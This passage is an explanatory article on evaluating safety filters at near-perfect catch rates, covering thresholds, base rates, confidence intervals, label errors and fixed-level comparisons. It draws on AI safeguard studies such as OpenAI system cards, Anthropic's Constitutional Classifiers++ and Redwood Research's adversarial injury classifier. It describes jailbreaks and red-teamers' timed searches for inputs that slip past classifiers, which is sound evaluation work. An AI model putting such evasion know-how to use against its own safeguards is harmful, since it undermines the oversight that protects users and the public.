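# How to compare detection and filtering classifiers at high catch rates

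## What do catch rate, false alarm rate and operating point mean?

A safety filter is a classifier that sorts messages, model outputs or an AI agent's actions into harmful and benign. Companies that offer large language models put these filters around the model so that even a user with a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's own refusals) can't obtain, for example, instructions for a biological weapon. Spam filters and disease screening work on the same principle, and most of the vocabulary comes from older fields like these. One way to compare two filters is to run both on the same harmful examples and count how many each catches. Once both catch nearly all of them, the comparison has to rest on other quantities, which are simple but easy to confuse with one another.

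### From a score to a flag

The classifier inside a filter gives each example a score, and a higher score means the example looks more like harmful material. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores at or above it. Some systems then refuse the request or cut off the answer, and others pass the exchange to a slower check.

Scores need not be probabilities. If an engineer doubled every score and the threshold, the filter would flag the same messages, because which messages it flags depends only on the order of the scores and where the threshold falls in that order. A threshold of 0.5 on one filter is therefore not equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on another, so comparing two filters at the same threshold is not meaningful.

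To measure a filter, testers run it on examples whose true label they already know. Each example then lands in one of four boxes.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

The basic rates are all ratios of these four counts. *N* stands for the total, TP + FN + FP + TN.

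| Term | Meaning | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | share of harmful examples that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate (TPR) |
| Miss rate | share of harmful examples that get through | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − catch rate | false negative rate (FNR) |
| False alarm rate | share of benign examples that the filter flags | FP / (FP + TN) | false positive rate (FPR), 1 − specificity |
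| Base rate | share of real traffic that is harmful | (TP + FN) / *N* | prevalence |
| Precision | share of flagged examples that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | positive predictive value |
| Flag rate | share of all traffic that the filter flags | (TP + FP) / *N* | forwarding rate, escalation rate |

The denominator of the catch rate counts only harmful examples, and that of the false alarm rate counts only benign ones, so neither rate changes if testers add more of one kind to the test set. The denominators of precision and flag rate include both kinds, so these measures describe a live service only if the test set has the same proportion of harmful examples as the service's traffic. Test sets almost never do, because testers add extra harmful examples to have enough to count.

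An operating point is the pair of catch rate and false alarm rate that one threshold produces. Neither rate is very informative alone. A filter can reach a 100% catch rate by flagging everything, but its false alarm rate is then also 100%. It can also reach a 0% false alarm rate by flagging nothing.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Suppose four harmful messages score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35, and five benign ones score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.80, the filter flags two harmful messages and no benign ones, so the catch rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 0%. At 0.70, it flags three harmful messages and one benign one, and the rates are 75% and 20%. To catch the last harmful message, the threshold has to drop to 0.35, where the filter also flags the benign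 message that scored 0.50. The operating point is then a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 40%.

Plotting all these points, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis, gives the ROC curve. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from Second World War radar engineering. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the filter flags nothing, and ends in the upper right, where it flags everything. A good filter's curve rises steeply and stays close to the upper left corner, while the curve of a filter that scored messages at random would follow the diagonal.

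The area under this curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number: the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The four harmful and five benign messages form 20 pairs. The harmful messages at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all five benign ones, the one at 0.70 outscores four and the one at 0.35 outscores three, so AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose, which becomes a problem when the filters being compared are all good.

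### Two invented filters

Suppose testers run two filters, A and B, on 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign messages. The figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly common.

| Catch rate | Misses (of 1,000) | False alarm rate, A | False alarm rate, B | False alarms, A (of 100,000) | False alarms, B (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 100 | 400 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 300 | 600 |
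| 99% | 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 12% | 3.0% | 12,000 | 3,000 |

At a catch rate of 95%, A is the better filter, with half as many false alarms as B. At 99%, B is better, with half as many as A, so the two ROC curves cross somewhere in between. Going from 95% to 99% means catching 40 more harmful messages, which adds 1,700 false alarms for A and 400 for B. A gives most harmful messages very high scores but ranks a few below many benign ones, so catching those few means lowering the threshold far enough to flag those benign messages too.

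### What the base rate does to a flag

The test set has one harmful message for every hundred benign ones, but harmful messages may well make up a far smaller share of real traffic. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 benign ones. In this example, both filters screen all million messages at a catch rate of 99%.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flag rate |
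|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% | 2.10% |
| Filter B | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% | 1.10% |

So a filter that catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 1 benign message in 100 is still wrong about ten times for each time that it is right. In the test set the precision of the same two filters at the same thresholds was 33% and 50%. Nothing about the filters has changed, only the mix of messages, and a precision figure without a base rate beside it is therefore close to useless. (Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, fares worse still. A filter that flagged nothing at all would be right about 99.9% of this traffic.)

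Before filtering, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 49.5 for A and 99 for B, so the odds become about 1 to 20 for A and 1 to 10 for B. Halving the false alarm rate doubles the multiplier, while raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% increases it by only about 1%.

The flag rate follows from the same three ingredients. With base rate π, catch rate *R* and false alarm rate *F*,

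$$\text{flag rate} = \pi R + (1 - \pi)F$$

and precision is the first term divided by the whole sum. When harmful messages are rare, the first term almost vanishes and the flag rate comes out close to the false alarm rate, as it does in the table (2.10% against 2.0%, 1.10% against 1.0%). This is convenient, because operators can read the flag rate off live traffic without labelling any of it. For any filter that does better than chance, the flag rate slightly overstates the false alarm rate.

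*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) applies this formula to cameras that inspect cloth, where a screener forwards suspicious frames to a second model that needs more compute. Defects appeared in 8.03% of frames, and the screener forwarded 53.4% of all frames. That 53.4% consists of 8.0 percentage points of real defects and 45.4 points of false alarms, so 85% of the forwarded frames had no defect. Dividing 45.4 by the 91.97% of frames without defects gives a false alarm rate of about 49%. With a rate this high, the second model's workload stays large even though defects are rare.

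### Where operators put the threshold

The choice of operating point on a ROC curve depends on how much harm a miss does and what happens to a flagged message, neither of which the curve shows.

Some operators want a very high catch rate, either because a single miss could do great harm or because a flag only sends the message to a second check. Both reasons applied to the biological safeguards in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025. A fast first classifier escalated anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which judged whether the response fell into a forbidden category. OpenAI chose a threshold that gave the first classifier a catch rate of at least 95%. In testing, its catch rate was 96.0% and its precision was 73.7%, so roughly one in four of the escalated conversations had nothing to do with biology. That precision is far higher than the 4.7% and 9.0% above, but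 the classifier had an easier target, since biology is presumably far more common in ordinary traffic than work on weapons. The reasoning model, which OpenAI tested on deliberately hard cases, reached a catch rate of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI accepted the lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

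The two-stage design is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection, in which a first layer that used little computation rejected the great majority of negative examples and left the heavier computation for the doubtful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, now with several first-tier classifiers, any one of which can escalate a conversation. Much like lowering a threshold, letting any one classifier escalate can raise the catch rate and the false alarm rate but never reduce either.

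A first stage needs a high catch rate because later stages cannot catch the attacks it misses. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of filters for attacks on web servers, tested a fast classifier named Jev on path traversal attacks (requests that try to reach files outside the permitted folder), a family held out of the training data. Jev escalated 99% of these attacks when it was allowed to escalate 5% of benign traffic. The study then put a model that needs much less compute in front of Jev. This model judges text by short runs of symbols, and it passed Jev only the 20% of traffic that it ranked highest. The combined system escalated only 19% of the attacks.

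In such a design, lowering the first threshold until the detector misses nothing can mean forwarding almost everything. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports on detectors for overlays, the boxes that cover part of a web page, tested on 2,364 pages. At a threshold of 0.10, one lightweight detector kept every true overlay but forwarded 98.9% of the pages, so it barely reduced the next stage's work. Its scores clustered so tightly around 0.5 that no threshold could filter out many pages without missing many overlays.

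False alarms still add cost when a second stage checks them. According to *Escalate or Close*, if the first stage forwards a share *b* of benign traffic, the second stage costs more overall than the first once each second-stage check costs more than 1/*b* first-stage calls. That threshold is 20 calls when *b* is 5% and 1,000 calls when *b* is 0.1%. At a catch rate of 99%, it is 50 calls for filter A and 100 for filter B, so a second check after B can cost twice as much before the second stage costs more than the first.

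When a flag blocks the user, the priorities reverse. Most people blocked by such a filter have done nothing wrong (19 out of 20 for filter A in the service above), and each of them loses a legitimate answer. Operators therefore set a very low limit on the false alarm rate first and accept whatever catch rate they can get within it. At a limit of 0.10%, filter A catches 90% of harmful messages. Filter B catches fewer, because it reaches 90% only at a false alarm rate of 0.40%.

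*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses both settings. In an early version, the researchers set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from the company's red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage, where a flag meant a refusal. They set that stage's threshold to flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The production version ran for a month on live traffic in shadow mode, scoring conversations without acting on them. Its first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues call this second figure the flag rate. Out of a million queries, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The original Constitutional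 Classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 in a million, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited how widely anyone could deploy the classifiers. Of the two invented filters, B would suit the first stage, at a catch rate of 99%, and A would suit the second.

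## Why does a catch rate near 100% stop telling filters apart?

Suppose testers run two filters on 1,000 harmful messages, and the first misses none while the second misses two. The first filter may be better, but the difference may also be due to chance, or the two missed messages may be harmless ones that were mislabelled. And if all 1,000 messages were blunt requests that any filter would catch, the test provides little evidence of how well either filter will catch disguised requests in use.

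Filters with catch rates this close to 100% have reached a ceiling, the range near a measure's best value where the test can no longer tell them apart. The usual causes are too few harmful examples, wrong labels and examples that are too easy. The cause matters because fixing one can make another worse.

### Too few harmful examples

In a test of 1,000 messages it should catch, a filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% will miss one on average, but in about 37% of such tests it will miss none. If a second filter has half that miss rate, the first will still tie with it or beat it in more than half of tests this size.

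The exact binomial interval shows how much a count of misses leaves open. With *k* misses in *n* harmful examples, its upper limit *U* is the miss rate at which a test would produce *k* or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit *L* is the rate at which a test would produce *k* or more only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^i(1-L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

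For 1,000 harmful examples the limits are as follows.

| Misses | Catch rate in the test | 95% interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Even if one filter has no misses and the other has five, the difference isn't conclusive. If two equally good filters have five misses between them, all five will fall on the same filter about 1 time in 16.

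When a test of *n* examples has no misses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/*n*. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with no misses in 1,000 examples therefore supports a miss rate below 0.3%, and a claim of "below 0.1%" needs 3,000 examples with no misses. (The table gives 0.37% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.) Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, adds that readers of a "no events" result should ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

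The number of examples can also be misleading, because the formulas assume that each one is drawn independently. A thousand rewordings of 50 requests are closer to 50 independent examples than to 1,000, and the bound for 50 is 6%.

Comparing two filters takes many more examples than bounding the miss rate of one. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test, which declares a difference between equally good filters 1 time in 20, with 80% power, meaning that the test detects the difference in question four times out of five. If the true miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each filter gets its own independent sample, the number of harmful examples per filter is about

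$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True miss rates | Harmful examples per filter | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

In every row, one filter misses half as many examples as the other, and testers need about 70 misses in total to show the difference. Misses become rarer as filters improve, so testers need more examples to collect that many. Few organizations have 47,000 distinct, well-labelled examples of serious misuse.

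Testers can often manage with fewer by running both filters on the same examples. Whatever both filters catch, or both miss, cannot favour either one, so only the examples on which they disagree count. If *b* is the share of harmful examples that only the first filter misses and *c* the share that only the second misses, the requirement becomes roughly

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{b+c}{(b-c)^2}$$

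How much this saves depends on how far the misses overlap. If the first filter misses everything the second misses, plus an equal number of other examples, then *b* is 0.05%, *c* is zero and about 16,000 examples are enough. If the two filters' misses are independent, you need 47,000 examples again, though the same set now serves both filters. Filters trained on similar data probably share many of their misses, so I expect the real saving to be between these extremes. A two-sided test at the 5% level also needs at least six disagreements to find a difference, because a five-to-zero split in either direction happens by chance 1 time in 16.

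### Wrong labels

A larger test set does not help if the labels are wrong more often than the filters are. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages, and the labellers mark all the harmful ones correctly but also mark 5 benign ones as harmful. A perfect filter flags the 1,000 harmful messages and passes the 5 mislabelled ones, so its apparent miss rate is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. A filter could only score better by making some of the same mistakes as the labellers.

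Label errors inflate the apparent miss rate more when the test set has a higher ratio of benign to harmful messages. If the same labellers mislabel 0.5% of 100,000 benign messages, they add 500 false "harmful" labels to 1,000 true ones, and the perfect filter appears to miss a third of the harmful messages. The share of "harmful" labels that are wrong is therefore a lower limit on the apparent miss rate, and it can be far larger than the labellers' error rate.

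*The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) simulated this problem for medical tests. With 100 healthy and 100 sick patients and no labelling errors, the simulated test had a catch rate of 97.0%. After a random 5% of the reference diagnoses were flipped, the measured catch rate fell to 92.9% and AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.940, though the test had not changed. The better the test, the more the errors distorted its results. McHugh and colleagues conclude that even small errors in the reference diagnosis can make it nearly impossible for a perfect test to meet a required catch rate of 99%.

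Label errors also hide differences between filters. If 0.5% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, true miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05% appear as about 0.60% and 0.55%. One filter still misses half as many harmful messages as the other, but showing this with independent samples now takes about 360,000 examples instead of 47,000. Pairing helps a great deal, because two good filters will both pass most of the mislabelled benign messages, which then drop out of the comparison. The mislabelled messages that remain favour filters that flag too much, because the test counts each one flagged as a catch.

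*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas that recover the true counts from the apparent ones when the catch rate and false alarm rate of the reference labels are known. In the example above, they turn the 1,005 "harmful" messages back into 1,000. But comparing filters with catch rates near 100% requires very precise estimates of the label error rates. If the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.7%, that range is eight times as wide as the difference between miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

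A more practical remedy is to recheck the misses, since there are few of them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did something similar for fifteen benchmarks of language models' abilities. Scores on such benchmarks often level off around 90% to 95%, and researchers then tend to blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move to a harder benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad labels or badly written questions explained more than half of the apparent failures. Blaming them for all the errors would still have hidden real failures, because on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model reached 100%.

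As Vendrow and colleagues point out, this kind of check cannot find a wrong label that every model agrees with. For a safety filter, the equivalent is a harmful message that the labellers marked benign and the filter passed, which the test counts as a success. Relabelling only the misses can therefore lower the measured miss rate but never raise it. Testers who want an accurate figure should also recheck a sample of the messages that the filter passed as benign.

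### Test sets that are too easy

Even with perfect labels and plenty of examples, two filters can tie because almost every example in the test set is easy for both. Suppose 99% of the harmful examples are blunt requests, which both filters always catch, and 1% are disguised requests, of which the first filter misses 10% and the second 5%. Their miss rates over the whole set are then 0.1% and 0.05%, and telling them apart takes 47,000 examples per filter. With only disguised requests in the set, it takes about 430 per filter.

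Testing on harder examples is by far the easiest way to separate filters that catch nearly everything, but it has drawbacks. The result no longer estimates the miss rate on ordinary harmful traffic, and the filter that does better on hard cases may not do better on the rest. People also disagree more about how to label hard cases. The source of the examples can also bias the comparison. If testers collect messages that got past filter A and then run both filters on them, A will by construction miss all of them, and B will look better even if it is worse.

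### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022 the AI safety organization Redwood Research ran into most of these difficulties in one project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's attempt to build a system that would almost never make one kind of mistake, as practice for a future in which a single failure of a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. The team chose an arbitrary mistake that people could easily recognize, a physical injury in a story. Lead author Daniel Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that academic researchers dislike benchmarks close to saturation because they leave little dynamic range. His team deliberately aimed for performance close to saturation.

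The system used a language model, which the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction, to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth. A classifier then scored the new sentence for signs that it introduced an injury or made an existing one worse. If the classifier rejected the sentence, the language model wrote another, and after 100 rejections the system produced nothing.

The team compared four versions of the classifier. The baseline learned from story excerpts that contractors had labelled. The other three also learned from adversarial examples, meaning text written to get past the classifier. The second version used examples people wrote by hand, the third added automatic paraphrases of those, and the fourth added examples people wrote with a software tool.

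To set the thresholds, Ziegler and colleagues tested how strict the filter could be before the stories got worse. Human raters compared a filtered and an unfiltered continuation of the same excerpt and picked the better one. If the filtered continuations won half the comparisons, filtering had not lowered quality. An excerpt for which no continuation passed the filter counted as a loss for the filtered system. The researchers found they could reject about a third of the proposed continuations with a negligible effect on rated quality, so they set very strict thresholds.

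They then tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new sentences, of which the labellers had marked 2,447 as injurious.

| Classifier | Misses (of 2,447) | 95% interval for the miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.01% to 0.30% | 25.5% |
| + manual | 3 | 0.03% to 0.36% | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 0.01% to 0.30% | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted | 2 | 0.01% to 0.30% | 24.5% |

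The intervals for the miss rate, computed with the exact method above, overlap almost completely. A paired test can't separate the classifiers either, because it needs at least six harmful sentences on which two classifiers disagree, and no two disagreed on more than three. The nine misses in the table come from four sentences, one of which got past all four classifiers. The baseline and the paraphrase version missed the same two sentences.

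The uncertainty in the labels was also large relative to the number of misses. Two people had labelled each test sentence, and they disagreed on 391 of them, which is only 0.39% of the test set but about a hundred times the number of distinct sentences missed. When the researchers reread the four missed sentences, they judged that one clearly described an injury and the other three were arguable. Without those three, the tool-assisted classifier would have had no misses and the other three classifiers one each. Some misses may also have gone uncounted. The baseline passed about 73,000 sentences labelled benign, and if 1 in 10,000 of those really described an injury, it had about seven more misses than the table shows.

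The false alarm rates are much more precise because the test set had about 97,600 benign sentences. The study's 95% intervals for them are only about half a percentage point wide and do not overlap. The tool-assisted classifier raised roughly 1,000 fewer false alarms than the baseline, so there were measurable differences in how many false alarms the classifiers' strictness caused, even though the test had too little data to rank them by their misses.

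A false alarm rate of around 25% would make a chatbot filter unusable, but it did little harm here because the language model only had to write another sentence after each false alarm. The baseline rejected about 27% of the test sentences, so if every excerpt were alike, the system would need about 1.4 attempts per accepted sentence. In practice, violent scenes took more attempts and quiet ones fewer. A story can continue in many equally good ways, and the reader never sees the rejected sentences. Ziegler told Filan that he would not expect such strict thresholds to be practical on tasks that leave less freedom. For example, a user who asks a chemistry question needs an answer to that question, and trying again does not help much if the subject itself sets off the filter.

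Retrying after a rejection complicates the safety figure. An excerpt that tends to lead to injuries causes more rejections and so more attempts, and each attempt is another chance for an injurious sentence to pass the filter. Excerpts with many rejections were therefore given more weight in estimating how often the whole system would fail. Without a filter, about 2.4% of sentences were injurious. With one, the estimates ranged from 0.002% for the tool-assisted classifier to 0.005% for the manual one, but every interval extended to zero, so the classifiers can't be ranked on these figures either.

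### Time to find a failure

The classifiers did differ in how long people needed to find a failure on purpose. Contractors looked for injurious sentences that a given classifier would accept. With the software tool, they needed 13 minutes per failure against the baseline and 26 minutes against the tool-assisted classifier. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes (95% interval 16 to 24) to 44 minutes (31 to 67), a factor of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5).

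In the main experiment, each contractor worked on the four classifiers in a random order, switching each day over two weeks. The interface rescaled the scores so that the threshold always looked the same. A second contractor checked that each reported failure really was an injury. The researchers then divided the total search time by the number of successes.

This works because deliberate search finds failures much faster than random sampling. The random test took more than 200,000 labels to find four distinct misses. To show a twofold difference between miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05% with random sampling, Redwood would have needed 47,000 injurious sentences, which means labelling nearly two million sentences if 2.4% are injurious. Deliberate search still needs about 70 failures in total to show a twofold difference, but at 13 and 26 minutes per failure, that takes roughly 11 hours per classifier.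 My estimate is probably too low, because it treats failures as independent, and contractors who find one trick tend to reuse it. The rule of three also applies to search time. If searchers find no failures in *T* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T* failures per hour, for searchers of the same skill using the same methods.

Search time measures how hard it is to defeat a filter deliberately, while miss rate measures how often harmful material gets through when nobody is trying to defeat it. In Redwood's study, search time doubled but the miss rate did not measurably change. Search time is arguably more relevant for a filter against determined misuse, but it depends on the searchers as well as the filter.

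Tools make an obvious difference. The same baseline classifier took 20 minutes to defeat without the software and 13 with it, so a time in minutes means little unless the report also describes the tools. The ratio between the classifiers was about two in both experiments, which suggests that ratios carry over better than absolute times, although two experiments are not much to go on. (Some testers count failures per thousand attempts instead, and that figure depends on the attacker in the same way.)

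Skill and incentives affect what people find as well as how fast they find it. Most of the contractors' failures only hinted at an injury, while one of the researchers, using the same tool, found an unambiguous death after about an hour. The contractors had good reason to stay near the borderline, because they were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious and got no reward for a more serious failure. Because of a miscommunication, labellers of the test data also had no "unsure" option, so doubtful cases often counted as successes. When a researcher rated ten failures per classifier without knowing which classifier had missed each one, those against the more heavily trained classifiers seemed somewhat milder. The 13 and 26 minutes are therefore not times to find quite the same kind of failure, and the gap may well have been larger for failures of equal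 severity.

The researchers also tested each classifier on the sentences that had fooled the others. (By definition, each classifier missed every sentence that had fooled it.) The later classifiers again missed fewer, so the harder test set separated classifiers that had tied on the random one. But its labels were less reliable. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, about 26 times the rate for the random sentences.

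A few months later Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), gave a much less favourable view of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He said that the team "fell well short" of its aim and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or removed the most blatant failures, one of which a colleague found in about 40 minutes. He also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. If so, the search time doubled partly because the classifier had learned one group's habits, and people with different habits might have found failures in the final classifier about as quickly as in the baseline. One way to check would have been to time new searchers, whose methods had played no part in the training, on both classifiers.

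## How do you compare false alarms at the same catch rate?

Redwood's four classifiers differed measurably in their false alarms, and the comparison was fair because their catch rates happened to be almost equal. Most filters come with thresholds that give different catch rates, so the one with fewer false alarms may just flag less. To compare such filters, testers adjust each threshold until every filter catches the same share of harmful examples, then count false alarms.

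### Finding the thresholds

Testers choose the catch rate *R* before they see any results. They run each filter on a set of *n* harmful examples and sort the scores. A catch rate of at least *R* allows *m* misses, where *m* is *n*(1 − *R*) rounded down, so the threshold is the (*m* + 1)th lowest score. With 1,000 examples and a catch rate of 95%, a filter can miss 50, so its threshold is the 51st lowest score. This is the highest threshold that reaches the catch rate, so it gives the fewest false alarms.

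The testers then run the filters on a second dataset without changing the thresholds. They count false alarms on its benign messages and misses on its harmful ones. They need to count misses again because each threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful messages in the first dataset and may catch a different share in the second. If filter A catches 95.4% of the new harmful messages and filter B catches only 93.8%, B's false alarm count is too low for a fair comparison. All rewordings of one request have to go into the same dataset, since otherwise the second dataset is not really new.

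### Fixing one rate or the other

This procedure gives the false alarm rate at a fixed catch rate, such as 99%. Testers can also do the reverse and measure the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate. To do this, they set the threshold on benign examples and then count how many harmful ones the filter catches. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), research on privacy attacks popularized very low fixed false alarm rates, such as those below 0.1%.

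For the two invented filters, the winner changes with the level under both measures.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate at 95% catch rate | 0.30% | 0.60% | A |
| False alarm rate at 99% catch rate | 2.0% | 1.0% | B |
| False alarm rate at 99.9% catch rate | 12% | 3.0% | B |
| Catch rate at 0.30% false alarm rate | 95% | below 90% | A |
| Catch rate at 1.0% false alarm rate | 95% to 99% | 99% | B |
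| Catch rate at 3.0% false alarm rate | 99% to 99.9% | 99.9% | B |

Comparing false alarm rates at the same catch rate measures the horizontal gap between two ROC curves, while comparing catch rates at the same false alarm rate measures the vertical gap. When both filters catch nearly everything, the horizontal gap is much easier to see, because both catch rates are close to 100% and can't differ by much. At a false alarm rate of 3.0%, the catch rates of filters A and B are less than one percentage point apart, but at a catch rate of 99.9%, A raises four times as many false alarms as B.

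A third option is to compare precision at a fixed catch rate. This ranks the filters the same way as comparing their false alarms, because the base rate and catch rate are the same for both. But whoever handles the flags can also see from it what share of them are harmful messages. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99.9% lowers A's precision from 24% to 0.8% and B's from 14% to 3.2%.

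### Out-of-distribution detection and the 95% level

Fixed-level comparison is standard in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to spot inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers usually report "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. The name is ambiguous because its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary images as positive, so a true positive is an ordinary image that the detector accepts and a false positive is an unfamiliar image that it accepts. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) would therefore be a safety filter's miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) counts the faulty inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a 95% catch rate. *Robust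 Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another's results while switching between the two definitions without saying so.

The two definitions rank filters A and B in opposite order, though a paper would report either result as "FPR95". On Gorbett and Blanchard's definition, A is better, with 0.30% against B's 0.60%. On the 2017 definition, B is better, because at a false alarm rate of 5% it misses at most 0.1% of harmful messages, while A misses between 0.1% and 1%.

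On either definition, a detector that guesses at random gets about 95%, not 50%. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) explains that if the scores of valid and invalid inputs overlap completely, a threshold that accepts 95% of the valid inputs also accepts about 95% of the invalid ones.

Papers use 95% mostly out of habit. Gorbett and Blanchard's only stated reason is that they follow past papers. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the measure for any percentage and uses 95% because it is the most common. A 95% catch rate is low for a filter against catastrophic misuse, since it allows 50 misses in every 1,000 harmful messages.

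Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that the field's usual measures take little account of how someone would choose the threshold. They propose a measure that also penalizes detectors whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie close together. A wide gap makes the threshold easier to place, but a detector with a narrow gap may separate the inputs just as well, because only the order of the scores determines which inputs a filter can separate.

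Another objection is that a threshold with a catch rate of exactly 95% is hard to set in practice. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which looks for poisoned examples in training data, makes this point. The exact false alarm rate also mattered little in this work, because throwing out some clean examples did not harm the retrained model.

Recent work still reports FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes it alongside AUROC because a detector in use runs at a single threshold, which determines its false alarm rate. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records, detectors with a high AUROC usually had a low FPR95 too, but two detectors with similar AUROCs had clearly different FPR95s. This supports reporting the false alarm rate at a fixed catch rate alongside AUROC, but it isn't evidence for choosing 95% over 99%.

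### Screening papers for medical reviews

Medical researchers arrived at the same measure while working on a different problem. For a systematic review, which collects all the studies on a question, they may have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant ones. Software can rank the abstracts so that people read only those above a cutoff. A relevant study below the cutoff is a miss, and an irrelevant one above it is a false alarm that someone has to read.

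The usual measure is work saved over sampling (WSS), which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2006. At a fixed recall *r*, usually 95%, it is

$$\text{WSS@}r = \frac{TN + FN}{N} - (1 - r)$$

The fraction is the share of papers that nobody has to read. The subtracted term is the share that researchers would leave unread if they read a random 95% of the papers, which on average would also find 95% of the relevant ones.

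*Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation* (Kusa, 2024) gives the example of a review with 2,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant. At 95% recall, screening software finds 190 of the relevant papers and misses 10. If it also correctly discards 1,350 of the 1,800 irrelevant papers, its work-saved score is 1,360/2,000 − 0.05 = 0.63. At this recall, the score for this review can range from −0.045, if the software discards no irrelevant papers, to 0.855, if it discards all of them. Both limits depend on the share of relevant papers, so 0.63 does not mean the same thing in reviews with different shares.

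Kusa, Lipani and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of work saved over sampling*, therefore rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. At a fixed recall, the number of missed papers is the same for every program tested on a given review, so it cancels, as does the constant 1 − *r*. What remains is

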